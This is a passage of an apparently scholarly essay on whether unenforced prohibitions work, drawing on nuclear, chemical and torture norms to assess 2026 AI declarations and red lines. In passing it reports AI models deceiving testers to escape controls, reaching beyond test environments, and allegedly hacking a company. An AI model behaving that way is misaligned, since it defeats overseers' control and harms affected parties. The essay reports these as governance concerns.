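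Simmons and Daniel Hopkins responded in the same year by matching signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and still found an effect. Matching can't account for unrecorded traits, and von Stein's model depends on assumptions about them, so neither study is conclusive. Joseph Grieco and colleagues later studied countries whose governments had changed political direction since signing, and found that the commitment still had some influence. This is better evidence of a constraint, because the governments in office were not the ones that had chosen to sign. But Article VIII is binding and the Fund regularly reviews its members' policies, so a nonbinding text would probably have less influence.

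### Franck's tests and the AI declarations

The AI declarations are generally weak on determinacy. The 1975 declaration defined torture, but the Paris Declaration doesn't define "frontier models" or "loss of control". It also doesn't explain which signals count as the "material precursor signals of serious harm" that signatories should share. The Beijing statement is clearer, though it also contains vague qualifiers.

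Symbolic validation depends on who took part in agreeing the rules. Stanciuc reported that about 50 people joined the Paris meeting in person or by video, including heads of government, researchers, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Developers may find a text easier to accept if they helped agree it, but other countries may think that companies wrote their own rules. According to the Dutch list, only nine of the UN's 193 members signed. Sierra Leone was the only African state among them, and none were from Latin America.

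The absence of the United States and China matters more. At the Security Council in September, the United States rejected international controls on AI while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The home governments of the most advanced developers therefore disagree about whether there should be international rules.

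One AI text does have nearly universal backing. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution calling on states to refrain from using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. Like the torture declaration, it has the General Assembly's backing, but it names no particular system or act. The Beijing red lines are more specific, but no government has endorsed them.

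Coherence is a problem because the Paris promises treat similar dangers differently. The shutdown promise covers models that a developer runs itself but not equally dangerous open-weight copies, and the promise on outside testing commits companies to different things depending on their existing practices.

The drafters tried to give the Paris text adherence by citing earlier initiatives, including the Seoul commitments, the leaders' Call for Control and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, but these are also nonbinding. By contrast, the torture declaration drew on a binding treaty, the UN Charter, and the Beijing line on weapons draws on two others, the biological and chemical weapons conventions.

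Amodei's proposal to the Security Council would do better on all four tests. Xinhua reported that he suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. That ban would be fairly clear, apply to everyone and extend a treaty that both the United States and China have joined. But Downs and his colleagues would point out that states that already accept a ban on biological weapons would have little to change. The AI ban would demand more if it also covered what developers let their models explain to users.

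### Which words have reached law and company rules

Some phrases from AI declarations appear in domestic rules. In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They warned of risks from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same words appear in recital 110 of the EU's AI Act of 2024, which attributes the concern to "international approaches".

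The recital also lists the risk of models making copies of themselves, in words that match a voluntary code of conduct the G7 countries issued in October 2023. The G7 list closely resembles one in the promises companies made to the White House that July. A recital creates no duty, but it guides how courts and officials read the articles that do. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the recital helps explain what those are.

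This is a real path from nonbinding texts to a law with fines, but it doesn't show that the declarations caused the law. The European Commission took part in the G7 talks while EU institutions were still negotiating the Act, so officials may have used the same list in both places. The EU also treats self-replication as a risk to assess rather than a capability that models must never have.

A definition got as far as the binding text. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, revised its nonbinding definition of an AI system in November 2023, and EU legislators adopted nearly the same wording. A shared definition mainly solves a coordination problem, so it can spread without penalties.

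Developers' published rules show a similar pattern. Microsoft and Amazon both linked the safety frameworks they issued in February 2025 to the promises they made in Seoul. Those promises probably influenced when the frameworks appeared and what they covered, but each company chose its own limits.

The influence of international prohibitions on domestic law is harder to trace. In November 2021, UNESCO's 193 members adopted a recommendation that AI should not be used for social scoring, the rating of people by their behavior or character. The EU's AI Act bans some forms of social scoring, but the Commission had proposed that ban seven months before UNESCO adopted its recommendation.

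No law, agency guidance or developer's rules can be traced to the Beijing red lines. California's 2025 law on frontier AI comes close to the red line on deception. It requires large developers to report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. But someone worried about the same danger could have written that provision without reading the Beijing statement, and it requires only a report, while the scientists wanted a ban. The governments' texts of 2026 are only weeks old, and the torture declaration took sixteen years to reach an American statute.

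## The nuclear and chemical weapons taboos

Taboos are the most fully internalized rules, so deeply held that people hardly consider breaking them. The usual examples are the prohibitions on using nuclear and chemical weapons. If states at war have left powerful weapons unused because they thought them unacceptable, a declaration might eventually help lead states to refrain from using dangerous AI for the same reason.

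But states also hold back for other reasons. A deterred government expects retaliation, and would use the weapon if that threat disappeared. A government may also avoid using it out of habit, without thinking its use wrong. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald 1999) therefore defines the taboo as the belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, rather than as the record of non-use.

Deterrence, habit and taboo would all produce the same record of non-use, so Tannenwald examined what American leaders said in private. Officials who cared only about military consequences should have discussed targets, stockpiles and the enemy's likely reply. Officials under a taboo should also have mentioned other people's revulsion at the weapons or their own conviction that using them was wrong. Only the conviction is a taboo in the strict sense. An official who would like to use a weapon but fears the outcry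 is still weighing consequences, much as the theories of esteem and reputation predict.

### American presidents and the bomb

In 1945 Truman's advisers mostly saw the atomic bomb as a bigger version of the bombs that had already burned down German and Japanese cities. By the Korean War five years later, attitudes had changed. A State Department official warned in November 1950 that the bomb had the status of "a peculiar monster", so the world would react very differently to its use than to an equally destructive conventional attack. When Truman let slip at a press conference that he was considering using it, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington.

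The U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff also had practical objections. They had few bombs to spare, saw few good targets in Korea, and feared that a disappointing strike would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. Tannenwald replies that officers who favored using the bomb tended to find suitable targets while those who opposed it tended not to, so distaste for the weapon may have influenced their military judgment. But a real shortage of targets could equally explain why some officers opposed using it.

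By 1953 the United States had 1,187 nuclear bombs, up from 250 in 1949. President Eisenhower wanted to treat them as ordinary weapons, and in March he agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that they had to destroy the "tabu" on using them. Dulles admitted that world opinion ruled out an atomic attack for the time being. Their discussion is strong evidence that the taboo was real, because both men disliked it and had no reason to invent it in secret.

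It is weaker evidence that the prohibition would have held. In May the National Security Council approved a plan to attack China if the peace talks failed. American forces would use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dugouts and then hit them with atomic weapons. China agreed to acceptable terms a few weeks later, so Eisenhower never had to make the final decision.

Vietnam is a harder test because the United States lost the war without using its nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, who advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson on national security, later said that there had been plenty of targets, such as ports and bridges, and that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation had mattered very little. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, privately urged both presidents never to use nuclear weapons first. In 1967 an official who listed seven ways to speed up the war put small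 nuclear weapons last and called them "virtually unthinkable".

In 1965, the weapons physicist Samuel Cohen briefed State Department planners on devices in which a nuclear explosion would only propel metal projectiles at the enemy, and even on one that would explode inside the United States. The planners opposed all of them. They objected to the nuclear explosion itself, whatever damage it did, as one would expect of a taboo.

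President Nixon had fewer scruples about nuclear weapons. In 1969 his staff drew up Duck Hook, a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam that might have included nuclear weapons, and he canceled it after large protests against the war. Tannenwald concludes that other people's revulsion at nuclear weapons restrained Nixon even though he didn't share it. However, most of the plan was conventional bombing, mining and invasion, so the protests may have deterred him from escalating the war in general rather than from using nuclear weapons in particular.

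American officials also had practical reasons not to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam. They feared a wider war with China. In 1967 a group of scientists advising the Pentagon, including Freeman Dyson and Steven Weinberg, concluded that small nuclear weapons would give the United States no decisive advantage there. They also warned that American use might encourage others to supply such weapons to the guerrillas, and that crowded American bases would be excellent targets.

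In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied ships in the Persian Gulf carried nearly a thousand nuclear weapons, but top officials hardly discussed using them. President George H. W. Bush had decided in December 1990 not to retaliate with nuclear or chemical weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones. Joint Chiefs chairman Colin Powell recalled in his memoir *My American Journey* (1995) that when the secretary of defense raised the subject of nuclear weapons, both men assumed they would never use them. Powell had the options studied anyway, and found that damaging a single Iraqi division in the desert would take a considerable number of nuclear weapons. His account supports both the taboo and the simpler explanation that the weapons were of little use, and the United States also had a conventional army that could win without them.

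Fear of setting a precedent is the rival explanation hardest to separate from a taboo. In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the political scientist T. V. Paul argued that leaders respect a tradition, which is weaker than a taboo, partly because they worry about their reputation and about encouraging others to use the bomb. Tannenwald found little sign of worry about precedent in the early 1950s, but by 1991 officials expressed it along with moral objections.

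Tannenwald claims that the taboo is a necessary part of the explanation, though not necessarily the largest part. The American record supports this. Fear of retaliation can't explain why the United States didn't use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and doubts about their usefulness can't explain the reception Cohen got. But these wars include no case of a president who badly needed nuclear weapons, expected them to work, and refrained only because using them was wrong.

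### What Americans tell pollsters

If a taboo has taken hold in a society, ordinary people should reject nuclear use even when it would be effective. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested this in *Atomic Aversion* by asking Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a Syrian laboratory, which the president could destroy with either conventional or nuclear weapons. When both had a 90 percent chance of success, about 19 percent preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 percent, about 51 percent did. People who opposed nuclear use seemed to do so mainly because they feared other countries would follow the example.

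In 2015, only 46 percent of Americans approved of the 1945 atomic bombings, down from 85 percent just after them, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). But respondents to those polls weren't asked to give anything up. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) recreated Truman's choice in an experiment. A representative sample read a mock news story in which Iran had killed thousands of Americans in an attack on an aircraft carrier and a ground war had stalled.

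The attack had killed 2,403 of them, the same number as died at Pearl Harbor. Readers could continue the invasion, at a cost of 20,000 more American soldiers, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017) gives the results:

| Strike on the city | Preferred it to the invasion |
|---|---|
| Conventional, killing 100,000 civilians | 67% |
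| Nuclear, killing 100,000 civilians | 55.6% |
| Nuclear, killing 2 million civilians | 47.7% |

About 59 percent said they would support a president who ordered either nuclear strike. In the first two rows, support was 11 points lower when the same number of deaths came from a nuclear bomb, which suggests that people have some aversion to nuclear weapons themselves, but this is a preference and much weaker than a taboo.

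Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, objected that the experiment had forced people to choose between two bad options. They repeated it with changes, which UMass Amherst describes. Asked to say in their own words what they would do, most people rejected both options and preferred negotiation, withdrawal or attacks on military targets. More than 80 percent agreed that civilians should never be the object of attack, and people were less willing to bomb the city after answering questions about law or ethics.

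People who considered the bombing before the legal question were also more likely to say that attacking civilians was legal. Both results suggest that a prohibition restrains people more when someone reminds them of it. But a president in a long war may face the forced choice that Carpenter and Montgomery removed, so their result doesn't show that the norm would hold when people face that choice.

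*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a larger version of the Iran experiment, conducted online with 2,957 Americans in 2024. Support for a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians was 13.8 percent when the story gave no figure for American losses, and rose to a peak of 50 percent when the ground war would kill 40,000 American soldiers. Support was higher in the 2015 survey, at 55.6 percent, even though only 20,000 soldiers were at risk. The drop doesn't necessarily mean the taboo has grown stronger, because the later study used a paid online panel with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats.

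The same study found that people could come to accept a nuclear strike by comparing it with a worse one. One group first chose between the ground war and a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million people, and 27.6 percent preferred the strike. When the researchers added the option of a strike that would kill 100,000, the group's support for some kind of nuclear attack rose to 40 percent. People who considered any nuclear use unthinkable would have rejected both strikes.

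People with strongly punitive views on subjects such as the death penalty were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as people with the least punitive views. A taboo that most citizens share may therefore fail if the one person who can order a strike doesn't share it.

Foreign opinion may restrain leaders less than Dulles thought. According to a 1950 American policy paper cited by Schwartz (2024), the public at home would support nuclear use, but many people in allied countries would doubt that such a war was just. In survey experiments in the United States and India, which Schwartz described in Lawfare, between 37 and 54 percent of people supported nuclear use, and support was no lower when an allied or partner country carried out the attack. The experiments covered only two countries, and none of the hypothetical targets had nuclear weapons. Even a mistaken belief about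 foreign opinion could have restrained Dulles, since leaders act on the reaction they expect.

These surveys weaken the idea that the public would stop a president from using nuclear weapons. They provide much less evidence about officials, who know more about the weapons, have worked under the prohibition for years and would be responsible for the deaths.

### How the prohibitions formed

Of the weapons cases, the nuclear taboo is the closest to a nonbinding prohibition, because for most of its history no treaty banned nuclear use outright. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) attributes the taboo largely to an international protest movement, the UN and countries without nuclear weapons. The United States opposed the taboo because American strategy relied on threatening to use the bomb.

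In 1961, the UN General Assembly declared that using nuclear weapons would violate the UN Charter. The vote was 55 to 20, with the United States against and 26 countries abstaining. The declaration was not binding, and its effect can't be isolated from those of antinuclear protests, the Cuban missile crisis a year later and the growth of the Soviet arsenal. Tannenwald thinks the order of events supports crediting campaigners for the taboo, since a tentative one had appeared in the 1950s, before the superpowers reached a nuclear stalemate.

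Campaigners eventually won acceptance for the view that any use of nuclear weapons is wrong. Military thinkers had traditionally judged a weapon only by how an army used it, which meant that dropping a small nuclear bomb on soldiers in a desert might be acceptable. Rejecting all nuclear use drew a much clearer line, but governments and activists had to keep defending it as engineers developed smaller bombs.

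Later treaties limited where states could put nuclear weapons and which states could have them. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that using them would generally be illegal, but couldn't decide whether it would be illegal for a state whose survival was at stake. A treaty that bans them completely took effect in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

The prohibition on chemical weapons began earlier and in a different way. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argued that the cruelty of gas can't explain the prohibition, because shells and bullets killed a larger share of the people they hit in the First World War. He gave more weight to an 1899 declaration in which governments at The Hague agreed not to use shells whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. Armies barely had such weapons, so governments gave up little by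 agreeing, but the declaration marked gas as a separate kind of weapon that needed special justification.

The agreement failed its first test in April 1915, when the German army released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres. Germany argued that cylinders were not shells, and both sides used gas for the rest of the war. Price argues that the early ban still mattered because opponents of gas could treat its use in the war as a breach of an existing rule. Supporters of chemical weapons also helped the prohibition by accident in the 1920s. To win public money, they exaggerated how powerful gas was, which made people more afraid of it.

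### Gas without inspectors

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. It was a binding treaty but provided for no inspections or penalties, so its record is better evidence about rules without enforcement than about rules without legal force. States could still make and store the weapons, and many reserved the right to use them against an enemy that used them first. The United States signed the protocol but didn't ratify it until 1975.

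Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936 although it had ratified the Geneva Protocol, and Japan, which had not ratified it, used gas in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas, which suggests that deterrence accounted for much of the restraint elsewhere. Price also noticed that Europeans associated the ban with "civilized" warfare, and so applied it less strictly when fighting people they considered uncivilized.

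During the Second World War, the armies fighting in Europe had large stocks of gas but didn't use them in battle, though the Nazis used gas to murder prisoners in extermination camps. Fear of retaliation is the obvious explanation. President Roosevelt promised in 1943 not to use gas first and threatened to answer any gas attack with gas. Germany had new nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but Hitler's advisers believed the Allies had them too.

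Armies had reasons besides fear of retaliation to avoid using gas in the Second World War. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro argued in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) that most armies disliked gas and had neglected to prepare for it, so their leaders had no attractive plan to approve. When Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs in July 1944 to consider gas attacks on Germany, they advised against it on practical grounds, and he complained that he couldn't overcome the clergy and the soldiers at the same time. Moral objections, military habit and fear of reprisals all favored restraint, so we can't tell from the war whether any of them would have been enough alone.

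Iraq, also a party to the protocol, used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s. In March 1988 its forces killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with gas at Halabja. UN investigators confirmed chemical attacks as early as 1984, but the Security Council imposed no sanctions for them. Exposure alone did not stop Iraq's government, which found gas useful and used it against people with few powerful allies.

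The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them. It created an organization in The Hague that inspects factories and checks that states destroy their stocks. Because the convention is backed by inspections and possible penalties, restraint since 1997 shouldn't count in favor of declarations that have neither.

Even the stronger rule, the Chemical Weapons Convention, didn't stop Syria from using chemical weapons. In August 2013, when Syria belonged to the Geneva Protocol but not the convention, its government killed at least hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus. Weeks later, under threat of American air strikes, it joined the convention and gave up the stocks it declared. International investigators later found that Syrian forces had used sarin again in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. The United States bombed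 Syrian targets after both attacks, and Britain and France joined the second time.

Proponents of the taboo can point out that Iraq and Syria denied or disguised their chemical attacks, and that few other governments copied them. A norm can survive a violation if everyone still treats it as one. This is a fair argument that the norm exists, but the norm did not protect the people attacked in Halabja and Damascus.

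### A weapons program under a treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing, making and storing biological weapons but has no inspectors. President Nixon had already renounced such weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks, partly because officials doubted that they were worth having alongside nuclear weapons. The government changed its conduct without a treaty to compel it, though weapons of doubtful value are easier to give up.

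The Soviet Union helped create the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons program, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian institutes. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but lacked proof until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program only in 1992.

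Soviet leaders may have assumed that the Americans were cheating too, so fear may have driven the program as much as bad faith did. Either way, they broke a binding promise for more than fifteen years because outsiders couldn't check whether they were keeping it. No one has shown that they used the weapons in war. The prohibition on use held up better than the prohibition on development, and violations of it would have been easier for others to notice.

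### Why some prohibitions lasted

The nuclear and chemical taboos had several advantages that AI prohibitions mostly lack:

| Condition | Nuclear and chemical weapons | AI prohibitions in general |
|---|---|---|
| A bright line | Any use in war crosses it | Often depends on degree, as with "substantial" help |
| Visible breaches | Explosions and victims are hard to hide | May happen inside a laboratory |
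| Vivid horror | Hiroshima, Ypres | Mostly predictions so far |
| Doubtful usefulness | Armies often had alternatives | Closely tied to abilities that companies sell |
| Time | Decades | Developers release new models within months |

These conditions are drawn from prohibitions that survived, so they are suggestive rather than proven, but they can be checked against prohibitions that failed. On 1 September 1939 Roosevelt made a nonbinding appeal to the warring governments not to bomb civilians from the air. Britain, France and Germany all accepted on condition that their enemies did the same. Germany bombed Warsaw within the month, and by the end of the war both sides had burned whole cities. Bombing civilians was widely seen as horrific, but the line between a military target and the houses around it was blurred, and commanders thought bombing would help them win.

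The usefulness of the forbidden conduct may matter even more than the clarity of the rule. A 1936 agreement forbade submarines from sinking merchant ships without first getting the crew to safety. The rule was clear and breaches were easy to see, but obeying it exposed submarines to attack. Within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States ordered its navy to ignore the rule. AI developers are likely to ignore a red line too if obeying it would make them lose the race.

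The case for expecting an AI taboo is still better than the table implies. In 1953 the nuclear prohibition had no treaty behind it, the most powerful government in the world wanted to destroy it, and its supporters were mainly protesters and weaker countries. It still made Eisenhower and Dulles hesitate. The line between nuclear and conventional weapons wasn't obvious at first, and people made it clear by insisting on it. Scientists and governments could draw a similar line around a forbidden AI ability, and the 1899 agreement suggests that it helps to name the ability before anybody depends on it. A prohibition can be useful well before it becomes a taboo if developers who want to violate it have to justify themselves.

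The strongest objection to the analogy is that the nuclear taboo forbids only use. Nine countries have kept nuclear weapons and plans for using them without breaking it. An equivalent norm for AI would let developers build a dangerous system as long as nobody used it to cause harm. The Beijing scientists wanted to forbid the ability itself, because a system that can act on its own might cause harm without anyone deciding to use it. Their prohibition is therefore closer to the ban on developing biological weapons, which the Soviet Union secretly broke.

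## How unenforced prohibitions backfire

An unenforced prohibition could lead more developers to do the forbidden thing than if nobody had forbidden it. Sceptics usually complain only that such a prohibition changes nothing.

### What a missing signature reveals

In the earlier worked example, a developer thought there was an even chance that others strongly disapproved of deceptive AI, and their signatures raised that belief to about 0.67. A refusal has the opposite effect. Suppose the developer cares most about one government, which would refuse to sign with probability 0.2 if it disapproved strongly and 0.6 if it disapproved weakly. If that government refuses, the developer's belief that disapproval is strong falls from 0.5 to

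(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25

Suppose the developer would lose 10 units from strong disapproval and gain 4 from shortening its tests. Before the declaration, it expected to lose 5 by shortening them, so it ran them in full. Now it expects to lose 2.5, so it shortens them. The government's attitude hasn't changed, but the developer now has a reason to think it is weak.

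Organizers take this risk whenever they ask for a signature. The government in the example has a 60 percent chance of signing, which would raise the developer's belief from 0.5 to 0.67, and a 40 percent chance of refusing, which would lower it to 0.25. Weighted by those chances, the average belief is still 0.5. Organizers therefore gain only if a signature would change more decisions than a refusal would.

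Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin observed this kind of effect in *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020). Shortly before the 2016 US election, they offered people in strongly Republican states money to authorize a small donation to an anti-immigration group. Just over half agreed when promised anonymity, but only about a third did when they thought others might find out. The gap disappeared among people who had first read that Donald Trump was almost certain to win their state, apparently because they learned that fewer of their neighbors would object than they had thought.

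Some absences from the Paris Declaration are more informative than others. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) lists the leaders of eight foreign governments, the US Treasury secretary and the heads of seven AI companies as participants in the meeting. All eight governments signed, so the United States is the only government on the list that took part but did not sign. China, Google and Meta are not on the list, perhaps because nobody invited them, but Cohere, Domyn and Synthesia signed without being on it.

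In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in the same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. This refusal is therefore weak evidence of what the administration thinks about dangerous AI. The administration seems to object more to international control than to the idea that some AI conduct is dangerous.

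That difference affects the calculation. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a government would refuse any international text on AI, whatever it thought of the content, and that otherwise it behaves like the government in the example. It then refuses with probability 0.6 if it disapproves strongly and 0.8 if it disapproves weakly, and a refusal lowers the developer's belief only to about 0.43. Trump had also announced his position weeks before the Paris meeting, so the missing signature added little information.

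Six weeks earlier, Google and Meta had signed a different text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI), as had OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reported that Microsoft did not sign it. Unlike Google and Meta, Microsoft later signed in Paris.

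A missing signature may therefore reflect who organized a text more than what it contains. Neither text is clearly less demanding, since the accord has firmer promises on auditors and boards while the Paris Declaration has more on publishing test results and shutting models down. This weakens the less charitable explanation that companies pick whichever text requires the least of them.

### When people can see that others break the rule

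People can learn from a rule what others think they should do, but when they see it broken, they also learn what others actually do. In a 1990 study, the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues tested how these two kinds of information interact in a hospital parking garage. They left a leaflet on each car's windshield and watched whether the driver dropped it on the ground. The garage was either clean or already littered, and an accomplice either walked past or dropped a leaflet in front of the driver.

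| Garage | Drivers who littered after the accomplice walked past | Drivers who littered after the accomplice littered |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14% | 6% |
| Littered | 32% | 54% |

Drivers copied the accomplice's littering only where many others seemed to have littered already. In the clean garage, littering fell from 14 to 6 percent, apparently because seeing one person litter reminded drivers that others kept the place clean. The study was small and the drop could be chance, but it suggests that one conspicuous violation of a red line need not stop others from respecting it.

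Cialdini's team later worked in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors were stealing fossilized wood. The researchers put marked pieces beside the paths and varied the signs. On one sign, they lamented that many past visitors had taken wood and showed several people doing so, and visitors took about 8 percent of the pieces. On another, they simply asked people not to take any and showed one thief behind a red bar, and visitors took less than 2 percent.

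Campaigners for AI red lines often argue that a ban is urgent because advanced systems already deceive their testers, but this also presents the deception as common. The White House accord has the same problem. Its signatories agreed to ensure that their models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways, but Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond their test environments. Companies reinforce the rule if they report such incidents as failures and fix them, but repeated incidents without consequences encourage more violations.

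A prohibition can do more harm than no prohibition once people are openly breaking it. *The Reversal Effect of Prohibition Signs* (2011), by Kees Keizer, Siegwart Lindenberg and Linda Steg, reports field experiments in which people who could see that others had broken a rule were more likely to break it themselves when a sign stated the rule. The sign made the disregard more obvious. These results strongly support the sceptics, although dropping a flyer as litter is a much more casual decision than releasing an AI model.

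### How a strict rule loses its informers

Many laws depend on private people to report violations, and most people won't report conduct they engage in themselves. Acemoglu and Jackson (2017) model this in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*. In the model, people meet in pairs, and each wants to behave roughly as the other does. A law sets an upper limit on some conduct. Someone who obeys it gains by reporting a partner who doesn't, because the authorities then fine the partner and force the partner's conduct down to the limit. If the limit is far below what most people do, most people break the law, which leaves few to report violations and makes breaking it safer.

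A simpler version with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each company deals with one other company, which will expose a breach only if it obeys the rule itself, and exposure costs the violator 10. Under a mild rule, companies would gain at most 8 by breaking it, so nobody does. Under a strict rule, the gains are spread evenly between 0 and 20. Half the companies would gain more than 10, so half break the rule. Now only half the partners would expose a breach, so the expected loss falls to 5 and three quarters of companies break the rule. The expected loss then falls to 2.5, and seven eighths break it. Eventually nearly everyone does, including companies that would have obeyed if the others had.

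In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, tightening a law makes people who still obey it behave better and people who break it behave worse, because the law-breakers now mostly follow one another's example. Stanford News (2014) gives the example of a supply chain in which a company that pays its value-added tax has to compete with one that evades it. People evaded about 30 percent of taxes in Greece in 2011, against 7 percent in Britain, and Acemoglu and Jackson attribute part of the gap to Greeks' reluctance to report evasion they regard as normal. The comparison is suggestive, but the two countries differ in many other ways, including how well their tax offices work.

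The model includes fines, so it applies only partly to a declaration. When no authority can correct a violator, a company gains less by exposing its partner, and the reporting may never begin. The model's result about strictness still applies. A developer could cross some of the Beijing red lines merely by building a more capable model, and if most developers did so, few would be in a position to accuse the others.

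### When a rule condemns what people approve of

In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, law-breakers do what others around them do. People who think a rule is wrong may also campaign against it and can win others over. *Inexpressive Law* (Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim, 2010) models what happens when a new law conflicts with norms that change slowly. Lawmakers hope people will adopt the law's values, but those who find it unjust may protest. *Unjust Laws and Illegal Norms* (Parisi, Carbonara and von Wangenheim, 2012) argues that such opposition can create norms that work against the law. If the protest is more persuasive than the law, people come to approve of the condemned conduct more than they did before the law. A society that had agreed can also split, as some people adopt the law's values and others move away from them.

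The model shows that this can happen, but not how often. Good evidence comes from the United States after the First World War, when several states barred the German language from their schools. In *Backlash* (2020), Vasiliki Fouka found that German Americans who had been children under these bans were later more likely to marry within their own group and give their children distinctly German names, and less likely to volunteer in the Second World War. The bans strengthened the identity they were supposed to weaken. But schools did stop teaching German, so people had more to resent than they would if the states had only issued a statement.

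American states banned dueling long before it died out, but juries rarely convicted. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in 1995 that a gentleman who cited the law to refuse a challenge still looked like a coward, and that one who accepted could look even braver for defying the law. He thought barring duelists from public office was a better approach, because a gentleman could then say he was refusing in order to serve the public. A rule may work better against a settled norm if it gives people an honorable excuse to break that norm.

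Openness is the settled norm in AI that a prohibition would be most likely to offend. Many researchers think sharing a model's weights is good for science and for smaller countries. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI's models had hacked his company. He said the safeguards on closed American models stopped his team from using them in its defense, so it used an open Chinese model instead. At the same meeting, Pakistan warned against safety measures that deny countries technology. A red line that seemed to ban open models could lead people to publish weights in protest.

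The Paris signatories avoided this conflict. In the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, developers acknowledge in one sentence both the danger of removing safeguards and the importance of "preserving the benefits of open-weight development". That explains some of the declaration's vagueness. Bans on deception or on helping with biological weapons would be less likely to provoke protest, because hardly anyone defends either.

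### Resentment of being told what to do

People may resist a rule even if they don't object to its content. Jack Brehm called this reactance in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966). In his theory, when people believe they are free to do something and then feel that freedom is threatened, they become motivated to restore it. They may do the forbidden thing, want it more, or turn against whoever forbade it. The reaction is stronger when the freedom is important to them and when the threat is heavy-handed.

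After the Miami area banned phosphate detergents in the early 1970s, Michael Mazis and colleagues found that women there rated the detergents more effective than did women in Tampa, where they were still legal. In a study reported in 1976, James Pennebaker and Deborah Sanders put signs against graffiti in university toilets. A stern order in the name of the campus police's head of security attracted the most graffiti, while a polite request from a minor official attracted less.

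Nonbinding rules may be especially likely to provoke this reaction. Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons (2012) told people about a planned reduction in speed limits. Those who thought it was certain to take effect became more favorable to it, apparently because they were coming to accept something they couldn't change, while those who thought it might still fail became more hostile. Governments and companies know they can ignore a declaration, so they have little reason to come to accept it.

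Tests with international rules give mixed results. Geoffrey Wallace (2013) found that telling Americans that torture violated international law modestly reduced their support for it. But in Turkey, which was hosting millions of Syrians, Kevin Cope and Charles Crabtree found that telling people that international law obliged their government to accept refugees made them less supportive of doing so (*A Nationalist Backlash to International Refugee Law*, 2020). Few Americans lose anything when their government stops torturing people, but the Turkish respondents were already bearing the burden of the refugee rule. AI developers and their home governments would be more like the Turkish respondents, since they would bear the burden of a prohibition on AI conduct.

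The effect of criticism also depends on who makes it. Rochelle Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) that governments mostly criticize their rivals, whose criticism is the easiest to dismiss as hostility, and that leaders can gain support at home by defying it. She and Erik Voeten studied the UN process in which governments review one another's human rights records. Governments were more lenient toward their friends, but they accepted criticism from friends more often than similar criticism from others. Accepting a recommendation is easier than carrying it out, so this is better evidence about whether governments resent criticism than about whether they change their conduct.

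Trump appealed to this resentment when he spoke of a "globalist scheme," and a week later he hosted American companies as they agreed to controls that an international body might have proposed. China has its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Each side would see a prohibition written by the other as a rival's demand.

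### Does a weak text displace a stronger one?

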